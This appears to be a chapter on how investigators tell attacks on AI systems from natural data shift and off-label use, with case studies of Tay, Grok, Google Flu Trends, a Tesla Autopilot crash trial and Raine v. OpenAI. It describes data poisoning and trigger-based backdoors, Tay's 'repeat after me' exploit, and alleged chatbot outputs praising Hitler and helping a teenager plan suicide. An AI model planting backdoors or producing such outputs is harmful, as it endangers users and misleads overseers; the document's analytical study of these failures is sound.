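A mild winter or a new virus variant changes a system's data for reasons unrelated to the system, whereas a spammer works out what a spam filter lets through and changes messages to match. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call spam and fraud detection adversarial environments. People in these environments keep adapting their inputs to the classifier's output, which can produce any kind of shift.

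If being spam determines the words in a message, as Storkey assumes, a spammer who sends twice as many messages causes label shift, because spam becomes more common while its wording stays the same. A spammer who replaces the words that the filter catches changes P(x|y), which is concept drift. In card fraud, a thief who learns that the bank checks purchases above $500 may switch to purchases of $40. This changes P(x), and it also changes P(y|x) because a $40 purchase is now more likely to be fraudulent.

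Each of these shifts could also happen without anyone trying to beat the model. Spam may double because sending email has become cheaper, and its wording may change because spammers have a new product to sell. Thieves may make more small purchases because shops have stopped asking for a PIN on them. The spammers and thieves are still acting maliciously, but they are not reacting to the filter or to the bank's model.

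### Would the inputs have been the same?

To separate hostile inputs from natural change, investigators can ask whether someone shaped the inputs because of how the model would respond. At the clinics, the inputs changed because winter ended, which would have happened whatever software the doctors used. The billing contractor, however, would have had no reason to alter X-rays if the software ignored the alterations.

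*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "natural adversarial examples" for natural inputs that are so hard for a model that they look like attacks. Researchers find them by hard negative mining, which means searching existing inputs for those the model gets wrong. Nobody made these inputs to fool the model, so they count as natural. But an attacker could run the same search and submit only the inputs it finds, so "shaping" the inputs has to include choosing them. If a model misreads one street photograph in 1,000, a batch in which it misreads every photograph is suspicious, even though all of them are genuine.

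The question is harder to apply to people who adapt to a scoring rule without malice. Hardt and colleagues (2016) model this in *Strategic Classification*. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x,x′), and picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x,x′)

where f(x′) is the value of the decision that the model makes about x′. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more, approval is worth $500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $20 to gain. Everyone between 575 and 599 will then pay to reach 600, because 25 points cost exactly $500. If 40 applicants had each score before, 1,000 people move up to join the 40 already at 600.

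These applicants shaped their inputs because of how the model would respond, but they only wanted a loan. The kind of shift they cause depends on how they gained the points. Suppose applicants who start at 575–599 have a 10% risk of default and those at 600 have a 6% risk. If the newcomers paid off debts and lowered their risk to 6%, P(y|x) is unchanged and the lender has only covariate shift. If they moved money between accounts for a week, their risk is still 10%, and the risk at a score of 600 rises from 6% to 10%, to the nearest percentage point, so the lender would see concept drift.

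*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) covers a broader version of the problem, in which the data depend on which model is deployed. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take it and the road fills up. The drivers are reacting to the model, but none of them wants it to be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex.

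An input can depend on the model without being hostile, so investigators also have to ask whether the person wanted the system to fail or to do harm. The question includes harm because someone who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam letters wants the system to work well.

### Poisoned data and biased data

Data poisoning is hard to recognise because the attacker acts before the model exists, guessing how it will learn. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added malicious records to the data of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A poisoning rate of 8% changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

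A poisoned file can be identical to one that careless or biased staff would have produced. Jones and Glocker in effect poisoned their own data when they relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Doctors who had overlooked the disease in the same patients would have left the same records. Deleting records leaves even less trace. If someone deletes half of the pneumonia cases from a hospital's files, the result is an ordinary example of selection on the outcome.

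Inserting records can leave a clue. Selection cannot add new kinds of case, so if the data contain a pair of input and outcome that never occurs in the population, something other than selection must explain it. The cause may be innocent, such as a typing error or a broken sensor. Attackers can also avoid using wrong labels. In the clean-label poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker does not control the labels, so someone who checks only the labels would not notice the attack.

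The release-day test sometimes fails as well. Ordinary poisoning makes the system worse from the start, just as a biased sample does, so the test points to the training data in both cases. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model err only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that such a model performs well on most inputs, including those that a customer sets aside to check it. The model would pass on release day and fail later, when the attacker starts sending the trigger, and the failure would look like a change in the world.

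| Case | Did the inputs depend on the model? | Did someone want it to fail or do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| An odd photograph that the model misreads | No | No |
| A batch of such photographs, chosen by an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant who pays off debts to reach the cut-off | Yes | No |
| Drivers who follow a traffic prediction | Yes | No |
| Records planted in a training file | Yes, on a guess about the future model | Yes |
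| Training records with careless labelling errors | No | No |

### How Microsoft and NIST draw the line

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard University catalogued eleven kinds of intentional failure and six kinds of unintentional failure. They define an intentional failure as one caused by "an active adversary attempting to subvert the system", and an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe.

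Distributional shift is on the list of unintentional failures. The paper's example is two game-playing agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulation, then failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. The list also includes natural adversarial examples, common corruptions such as fog or noise, and incomplete testing, which means that nobody tested the system in the conditions it was meant for. On realistic testing, the paper cites researchers who argue that the wind is more likely to knock down a stop sign than an attacker is to alter one.

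Putting distributional shift on only one of the two lists suggests that attacks do not cause it, which contradicts Moreno-Torres and colleagues. The lists make more sense as a division by motive than by what happened to the data, since noise appears on both. Siva Kumar and colleagues call it a perturbation attack when an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan reads as abnormal, and a common corruption when noise gets into an image by accident. Their scheme also has no obvious place for the loan applicants, who respond to the model without trying to subvert it.

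In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues published the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers only attacks. They acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but leave those out of scope. They define an attack on the integrity of a predictive system as "a deliberate interference" that makes it perform badly at its intended task and produce the predictions the attacker wants. This definition excludes the navigation app's drivers. It also means that an investigator has to establish that the interference was deliberate before the taxonomy applies.

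For generative systems such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues add a category of misuse, in which people try to get round a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. Whether something counts as misuse depends partly on what the developer has chosen to restrict.

They distinguish control of the training data, the model, the inputs in use and the source code from query access, which is only the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. Investigators can use these distinctions to test a claim of attack by checking whether the suspect had the access that the supposed attack required. The billing contractor would have needed control of the X-rays before the software read them, or access to the company's files years earlier to poison the training data.

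An incident can be an attack even if no one broke into the system. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of their eleven kinds of attack, including perturbation and poisoning, involve no unauthorized access in the traditional sense. The attacker submits a query or a post as any other user would.

### Evidence of intent

A statistical test for shift asks how surprising the new data would be if they came from the same distribution as the old. A low probability is evidence of a difference. To say anything about motive, the data would have to be more likely under one explanation than under the other:

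odds of attack after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | attack) / P(data | natural change)

If an attacker and a faulty scanner would produce the same X-rays with the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the X-rays do not change the odds of an attack versus a fault. More X-rays of the same kind do not help. Investigators need a feature of the data, or a record from outside it, that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

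**Dependence on the decision boundary** is one such feature. The lender has no applicants from 575 to 599 and a cluster at 600. If the lender moves the cut-off to 620 and the cluster follows, the applicants are almost certainly responding to the rule. At the clinics, the contractor altered only images that the software would otherwise have cleared. At a prevalence of 20%, the software would have correctly cleared 720 of every 1,000 patients. A scanner that put false shadows on 300 images at random would affect about 216 of those 720 and 84 of the other 280. If investigators recover the original images and find that all 300 altered ones came from the 720, they can rule out a random fault.

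That pattern still does not prove fraud, because a technician who sharpened every image the software had cleared, as a second check, could produce a similar pattern. The contractor earned a fee on each follow-up scan, so payment records would be better evidence of motive.

Timing can help show whether users caused a change. If inputs start to change the day after a company publishes its scoring rule, that suggests people are adapting to the rule. If the system's behaviour changes within hours of an update while the inputs look much as they did the day before, the update is a more likely cause than the users.

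Coordination between accounts is evidence of hostile use if the accounts share something that independent users would not, such as instructions posted on a forum or a single owner. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because jokes and slogans spread without anyone organising them. Even organised users may mean no harm, as when a teacher tells a class to try the same chatbot.

Much of this evidence is available only if someone kept it. Microsoft warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users' privacy but make it harder to work out how an attacker manipulated a system. It adds that bad behaviour can emerge from several factors at once, and that an investigation may narrow them down without tracing the behaviour to a single defect.

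### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn conversational habits from the public, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company withdrew it less than 24 hours later because of its racist, sexist and antisemitic posts. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Microsoft's explanation changed quickly. Ingram (2016) quotes its statement from the next day that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which makes the failure sound like a side effect of learning. In an apology on March 25, Microsoft executive Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Three years later, Siva Kumar and colleagues cited Tay as an example of data poisoning, saying that the system used some past conversations as training data and that this tainted later ones. Two of the five, including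 Siva Kumar, worked at Microsoft and the other three at Harvard, so their classification is not fully independent confirmation of the company's account.

Tay's learning may not have been the main problem. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) at first described this as poisoning, then withdrew the claim. Its author searched Tay's posts and found no evidence that the planted text had reappeared later, only that people had circulated pictures of the repeated posts. If this is right, users wrote inputs that made Tay say offensive things through a working function, but they did not poison it.

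Repetition cannot explain every offensive reply, however. An entrepreneur, Ben Rubin, asked Tay to summarise an encyclopaedia entry. A writer for MIT Technology Review replied to Rubin that Tay probably could not do it, because it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay answered them both with a sexually violent remark about Swift, although nothing in the exchange invited one. Tay may have learned to make such remarks from hostile users, or it may have been capable of them when Microsoft released it. Investigators could test which explanation is right by putting the same harmless questions to the version from the morning of March 23 and to the last version before the shutdown.

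Inputs can be hostile whether or not Microsoft should have expected them. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software that learns from the public always has this sort of weakness. They say developers who cannot predict exactly how such software will behave should at least expect it to surprise them. They also argue that staff should have monitored Tay's posts closely during its first day. They had published a warning about the responsibilities of such developers in 2008.

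Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for Tay's release by building in a lot of filtering, running user studies with diverse groups and stress-testing Tay under a variety of conditions. Miller and colleagues' general argument does not show that the developers should have foreseen this particular trick. But Microsoft had released Tay to anyone on Twitter, so its reference population included people who enjoy provoking a bot. Testing without enough of these people is also what Siva Kumar and colleagues call incomplete testing. An attack and inadequate testing are both plausible explanations, and both could be correct.

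### Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent sexual fantasies about a user. Musk first blamed the people talking to it, saying in a July 9 post that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too "eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025).

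Three days later xAI blamed an update that it said had restored outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions were live for 16 hours. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that they told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human. xAI said that Grok had therefore prioritized matching earlier posts in a thread, including "unsavory" ones, over responding responsibly.

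Musk also combined the two explanations. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a post that blamed "a system prompt regression" for allowing people to manipulate the bot. (A system prompt is a provider's standing instructions to a chatbot.) But in a later letter to lawmakers, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI called the cause "a bug, plain and simple".

The combined explanation is coherent, and engineers could test it by replaying old threads under both sets of instructions. Suppose they used 1,000 threads in which users tried to provoke Grok and 1,000 ordinary ones, and counted the offensive replies:

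| | Provoking threads | Ordinary threads |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier instructions | 10 | 0 |
| Instructions of July 7 | 300 | 5 |

In these invented figures, provocation alone produces 10 offensive replies and the instructions alone produce 5, so most of the 300 needed both. If the bottom row had been 300 with provocation and 280 without, provocation would explain almost nothing. If the top row had been 290 with provocation and 0 without, the update would hardly matter.

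The public evidence suggests that the update is a more likely cause of the sudden change than manipulation. Extremist posts were on X before July 7, but the worst of Grok's replies came within hours of the new instructions. Some users clearly asked for offensive material. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) includes a letter that cites requests for violent fantasies and for help with breaking into someone's home. But CBS News found that Grok had repeatedly referred to a person who seems to have been fictional, admitted the mistake, and then continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Grok matching the tone of a thread could explain this behaviour, but the behaviour is weak evidence that a user was steering it. Whoever invented the person may have been trying to provoke human readers rather than influence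 Grok.

The update may not be the whole explanation either. Axios reports that Grok had repeated an antisemitic claim about Hollywood on July 5, two days before the change that xAI blamed. xAI made a different update on the Sunday between those dates. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that this update included an instruction to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased. Axios also cites an observer who said that Grok had already used an antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times. The members of Congress who signed the Gottheimer letter asked why they should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data. Instructions can bring out such patterns only if the model has already learned them.

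xAI had strong reasons to expect the inputs. The Irish Times (2025) points out that Grok, unlike other chatbots, has access to all of X's data, which makes it more likely to repeat what is there. In June, Musk had asked X users to suggest "divisive facts" in connection with a planned rewrite of Grok, and Axios reports that the suggestions included Holocaust denial. The company had therefore seen a sample of the material a month before it ran instructions that told Grok to match the tone of posts. In a further letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what testing xAI does before release.

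A model can change its own inputs without an attacker. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports xAI's explanation of why a newer version, Grok 4, also gave its surname as "MechaHitler". The model has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral jokes about its predecessor. Those pages existed because of what an earlier Grok had said, which makes this a case of performative prediction in the broad sense. The people who wrote them were mostly making fun of the first failure, and they didn't need to intend another one to contribute to it.

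### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the volume of certain searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures about two weeks later. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the service had overestimated the official figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

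Lazer and colleagues distinguished two ways people could have changed the data. In "blue team" dynamics, the provider alters the service that generates the data. In "red team" dynamics, users try to manipulate the data for their own ends. Their example came from Twitter, where political campaigns and companies try to make their candidate or product trend because they know journalists watch the site.

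"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that Google's own changes to its search service may have caused its overestimates of flu. Google began suggesting additional search terms in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people with flu used to make 300 relevant searches, and the suggestions raise that to 450. A model built on the old ratio will report 50% more flu even though the number of patients has not changed. People with flu are now producing different data, so P(x|y) has shifted. The searchers were not trying to mislead anyone, and Google's engineers were trying to improve the search page.

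A popular alternative explanation was that news coverage had frightened healthy people into searching for flu. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this might have contributed in the 2012–13 season, but it could not explain estimates that had been too high for more than two years. They could not measure the effect of Google's changes directly because outsiders had no access to the search data. Their explanation remains an inference from the timing and from related search patterns.

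Google was better placed than Microsoft or xAI to expect the change in inputs, because its own staff had caused it. It could also have routinely compared its estimates with the official CDC figures. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends did, so this simple check would have exposed the error long before anyone had to decide who was to blame.

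## Use outside the intended purpose

The clinics that X-rayed job applicants had found a new use for software they already owned, and were not trying to make it fail. To decide whether to blame that use for the drop in precision, an investigator needs to know what the company had offered the software for.

### Purpose, label and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for a system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Investigators have to look for that intention in the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A sales claim therefore counts as evidence alongside the manual, but a limit that the engineers discussed among themselves and left out of all these documents does not.

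The term "off-label" comes from medicine, where the label of a drug or device lists the conditions and patients for which a regulator has approved it. A doctor who prescribes a drug for a different illness, or gives it to a child when the label covers only adults, uses it off label. This is usually legal in the United States and can be good medicine. Most AI systems have no approved label, so for them the term means any use for a task, population or setting outside the intended purpose, without hostile intent. Such a use may work well.

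Point 13 of the same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not require ill will, so it covers a tired nurse who treats a risk score as a diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, apply the word "misuse" to people who try to get round a developer's restrictions, so the word could have either meaning when an incident report gives it as the cause.

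### A new choice or changed conditions

Investigators can distinguish off-label use from natural change by asking whether someone chose a new task, population or setting for the system, or whether conditions changed while people kept using it as before. The decision to X-ray job applicants is an example of the first, and the end of winter is an example of the second.

The clinics can check which of the two explains their figures if they recorded why each person came. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people they X-ray, 250 have a cough and 750 are healthy job applicants. Fifty of the coughing patients have pneumonia. The software flags 45 of them and 20 of the 200 who have only a cough, so precision among coughing patients is 45 out of 65, or 69%, just as in the company's tests. It also wrongly flags 75 applicants, which lowers overall precision to 45 out of 140, or 32%. If the end of winter were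 responsible instead, precision would have fallen to 32% even among the coughing patients.

A tool can also end up being used outside its intended purpose without anyone choosing that. Suppose a hospital closes its children's ward and sends teenagers to an adult ward, where nurses rely on a tool that the provider offered for adults only. The managers made a decision about beds and may never have thought about the tool. The nurses kept to their usual routine, but their patients changed, and using the tool on teenagers is off label according to the provider's statement. It is correct to describe this both as a change in conditions and as off-label use. A report needs both descriptions to explain why the teenagers were there and why their presence mattered.

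### One department at a time

Scope creep is off-label use that builds up gradually, without any single decision to change the purpose. Imagine a hospital that buys software to warn nurses when patients on its heart ward are likely to deteriorate. The lung ward asks for it next, and other departments follow. Suppose that in every department the software flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate and gives no warning for 90% of those who don't.

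| Ward, in order of adoption | Patients who deteriorate | Precision of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 20% | 67% |
| Lung | 16% | 60% |
| General medicine | 12% | 52% |
| Surgery | 9% | 44% |
| Short stay | 6% | 34% |

Each manager who compares results with the previous ward's sees precision fall by about ten points at most, but it is now half what it was in the heart ward. Nobody decided to adopt an alarm for the whole hospital, but somebody chose each extension, so investigators can still apply the criterion at each step. They have to compare each ward with the provider's statement, because a comparison with the previous ward will almost always look reassuring.

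Scholars of surveillance and technology law call a similar process function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) remarks that they seldom feel a need to define it, and proposes defining it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops argues that the change is transformative because it looks linear but turns out to be a change of kind. At the hospital, this might happen when a manager starts using the number of warnings to decide how many nurses each ward gets. The software would have changed from a prompt to look at a patient into a rule for allocating staff, and nurses could object to that even if every warning were correct.

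An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that function creep is how they normally operate rather than an exception. If this is right, a provider whose customers can easily use its software on new data should expect them to do so, though it may be unable to predict which new use they will choose.

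### Conflicting documents and open-ended models

The criterion assumes that investigators can identify the intended purpose. Suppose a provider's advertisement shows a recruiter ranking applicants with its software, but its terms of service forbid any use in hiring. A recruiter does what the advertisement shows, and the software rejects good candidates. Article 3 lists both sales materials and instructions without giving either precedence. The provider will argue that the purpose includes only uses that all its documents permit, and the recruiter will argue that support in any one of them is enough.

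The recruiter's reading seems closer to the text. Advertisements mostly promote uses, and the definition would have little reason to mention advertisements if the small print always overrode them. Even if the provider is right that the use was off label, it could hardly call that use unforeseeable after advertising it.

General-purpose models raise a different problem because they have no narrow intended purpose. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The policy allows a very wide range of uses and lists the exceptions, so screening CVs is outside the intended purpose because it is one of those exceptions. It could also give the company the legal duties of a provider.

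Suppose a customer asks a general-purpose assistant to summarise a lease and it gets the rent wrong. If the provider offered the model for any kind of text and its policy doesn't mention leases, the provider can't blame the customer for using the model outside its intended purpose, any more than the manufacturer of a car that is supposed to drive itself anywhere could blame a driver for where they took it. A company further along the supply chain may set a narrower purpose. If a software firm builds a lease checker on the model and offers it for residential leases, checking a shop lease is outside the firm's stated purpose but still within the model's.

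### With and without a shift

Off-label use usually involves a distribution shift, because a new population, such as the job applicants, has its own mix of inputs and outcomes, and a new setting may have different equipment.

But a system can be the wrong tool for a decision even if the data have not changed. Suppose the clinics go back to X-raying only patients with a cough and a fever, in winter, when 20% of them have pneumonia. To save time, the clinics prescribe antibiotics to every flagged patient without asking a doctor to look at the image. P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) all match the company's tests, but precision is 69%, so 80 of every 260 flagged patients are treated for a pneumonia they do not have. That error rate was acceptable when a flag only moved an image to the top of a doctor's pile. Police make the same kind of mistake when they treat a face recognition lead as an identification.

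A prediction can also be correct but unsuited to the decision it is used for. For example, a provider might offer clinics software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, to help them plan their day. A manager instead uses it to choose 100 patients for a reminder call. Of the 100 patients at highest risk, 60 would miss their appointments, mostly because they have no transport, and calls would bring in only 3 of them. Of 100 patients at medium risk, 30 would miss their appointments, mostly because they forget, and calls would bring in 15. The manager calls the highest-risk group and prevents 3 missed appointments instead of 15, although the software's predictions were correct for both groups. The manager needed to know how much a call would help, but the software predicted only who would be absent. Because the calls change who turns up, the misapplication may then cause a distribution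 shift.

The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a different case, because health systems were supposed to use it to choose patients for extra help. The fault was in the choice of cost as the label, so following the instructions would not have prevented it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured. Neither had agreed to any conditions for using Autopilot. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla.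 Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes it as the first such case with a third party as the victim.

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), where she decided which claims could go to a jury. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" by a fully attentive driver, and warned drivers not to use it where pedestrians might be present. McGee was driving on a mostly unlit two-lane rural road where people often walked and stopped their cars. By the manual's standard, he was using Autosteer on the wrong road and without paying attention.

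The car still let McGee switch Autopilot on there. Its cruise control had a limit of 45 miles per hour on roads that were not highways, which McGee overrode by pressing the accelerator. The software must therefore have had some way of telling highways from other roads, which Tesla used to limit the car's speed but not to keep Autopilot off.

Tesla's publicity also differed from its manual. In one commercial, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, although he testified that he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving hands-free. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car.

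Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot so that it worked only on the big roads it was designed for. They said Cadillac's Super Cruise already had such a restriction by 2019. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had advised Tesla and five other carmakers to limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB gave this advice after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, and Tesla did not respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Because it reached this conclusion after Tesla sold McGee the car, the NTSB's earlier advice is better evidence of what Tesla knew at the time of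 the sale.

Tesla also had records of McGee's own driving. In three months, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autosteer for the rest of a trip because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning would have caused a second.

Tesla replied that the crash was McGee's fault. Engineering guidance at the time left the driver to decide when to use such features, and the law did not require a foolproof product. The automatic emergency brakes were designed to avoid a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that he might have reached for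 his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without it.

The road was outside the stated conditions, but an unfamiliar road does not seem to be why the car failed to stop. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake. If Tesla was right about the brakes, McGee relied on the car for something it was not built to do. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the car had malfunctioned, but she could not tell whether the emergency brakes had failed on their own or Autopilot had suppressed them. Either explanation could hold even if the camera images were similar to those in Tesla's training data.

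The collision warning system was designed to monitor up to 525 feet ahead, which the car covered in just under six seconds at 62 miles per hour. A driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that a warning might have prevented harm to two people, while Tesla could argue that McGee had almost twice as long to react as the system did.

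Bloom refused to treat McGee as the only cause. Under Florida law, several causes can each be a substantial factor in an injury, and under one test a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers would expect "when used as intended or in a manner reasonably foreseeable". Bloom also rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. The relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and reasonable people could disagree about whether everyone knew of it.

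On August 1, 2025, the jury found both McGee and Tesla responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Law360's figure of $329 million for the verdict includes McGee's share. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

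Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that Tesla has since avoided a jury trial in a similar case by settling a claim over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck.

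The case also shows how much an attribution can depend on evidence that only the provider holds. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having certain data from the crash, but an independent researcher retrieved them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say in their complaint that he first used the chatbot for homework and later confided in it. They allege that it eventually discussed methods of suicide with him and helped him plan his death, and they call this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions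 of suicide by their son. The law firm Tyson & Mendes highlights the allegation that OpenAI could detect such a crisis and intervene, but did not.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 with a filing, quoted by Futurism, that attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that OpenAI cited its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, along with a provision that users will not rely on its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said the complaint used selective portions of the conversations. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

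OpenAI's list contains several different claims. A use is unauthorized if the terms forbid it, unintended if it lies outside the intended purpose, and unforeseeable only if the company had no good reason to expect it. A company that forbids users to ask about self-harm presumably expects some of them to ask. If the complaint is right about the flags, OpenAI's system was also recording the subject of the conversations as they happened. OpenAI could reply that expecting users to mention suicide is different from expecting months of conversation to develop as these did. But that argument is about how severe the outcome was, and the kind of use would still be foreseeable.

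Raine's shift from asking for homework help to confiding in the chatbot resembles scope creep, because he never had to decide on a new purpose. But it is hard to say what purpose he departed from, since people talk to a general chatbot about both schoolwork and their lives, and the only boundary is the rule on self-harm.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, it doesn't explain the chatbot's replies. Engineers could replay the conversations and compare how often the model responds safely to the same message early and late in a long exchange. If the rate fell from 99% to 70%, for example, the length of the conversation would be part of the cause. OpenAI allows long conversations, so OpenAI, not the user, would be responsible for any gap in testing them.

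The complaint and OpenAI's response are claims that each side has to prove, so neither is a basis for dividing responsibility as the Florida jury did after hearing evidence from both sides.

### Misuse as a design failure

The plaintiffs in both cases treat foreseeable misuse as a design failure. People predictably do things that a provider warns them against. A warning has to work on each user every time, but the provider can sometimes prevent a misuse for everyone at once by changing the design. If a practical change would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, the decision to leave it out is one of the causes, however careless the user was. Under Florida's similar risk-utility test, the question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it.

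Tesla answers that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) develops this argument. The plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking geofencing, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for phantom threats and cause a rear-end collision. It also warns that if adding one safety feature makes a manufacturer liable for leaving out others, manufacturers will add fewer.

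Both sides may be factually correct about geofencing. If Cadillac's system was geofenced, then geofencing was feasible, but one manufacturer's practice does not make it customary. The Chamber's point about braking is stronger because the braking feature could itself hurt people.

Foreseeability alone can't settle the argument, since almost any product will foreseeably injure someone. The effects of the alternative design also matter. Suppose limiting a steering feature to highways would prevent 10 serious crashes a year among drivers who trust it too much on minor roads. If the feature also prevents 4 crashes a year on those roads by keeping attentive drivers in their lane, the limit would prevent 6 crashes a year overall. If the feature prevents 15 instead of 4, there would be 5 more crashes a year with the limit than without it.

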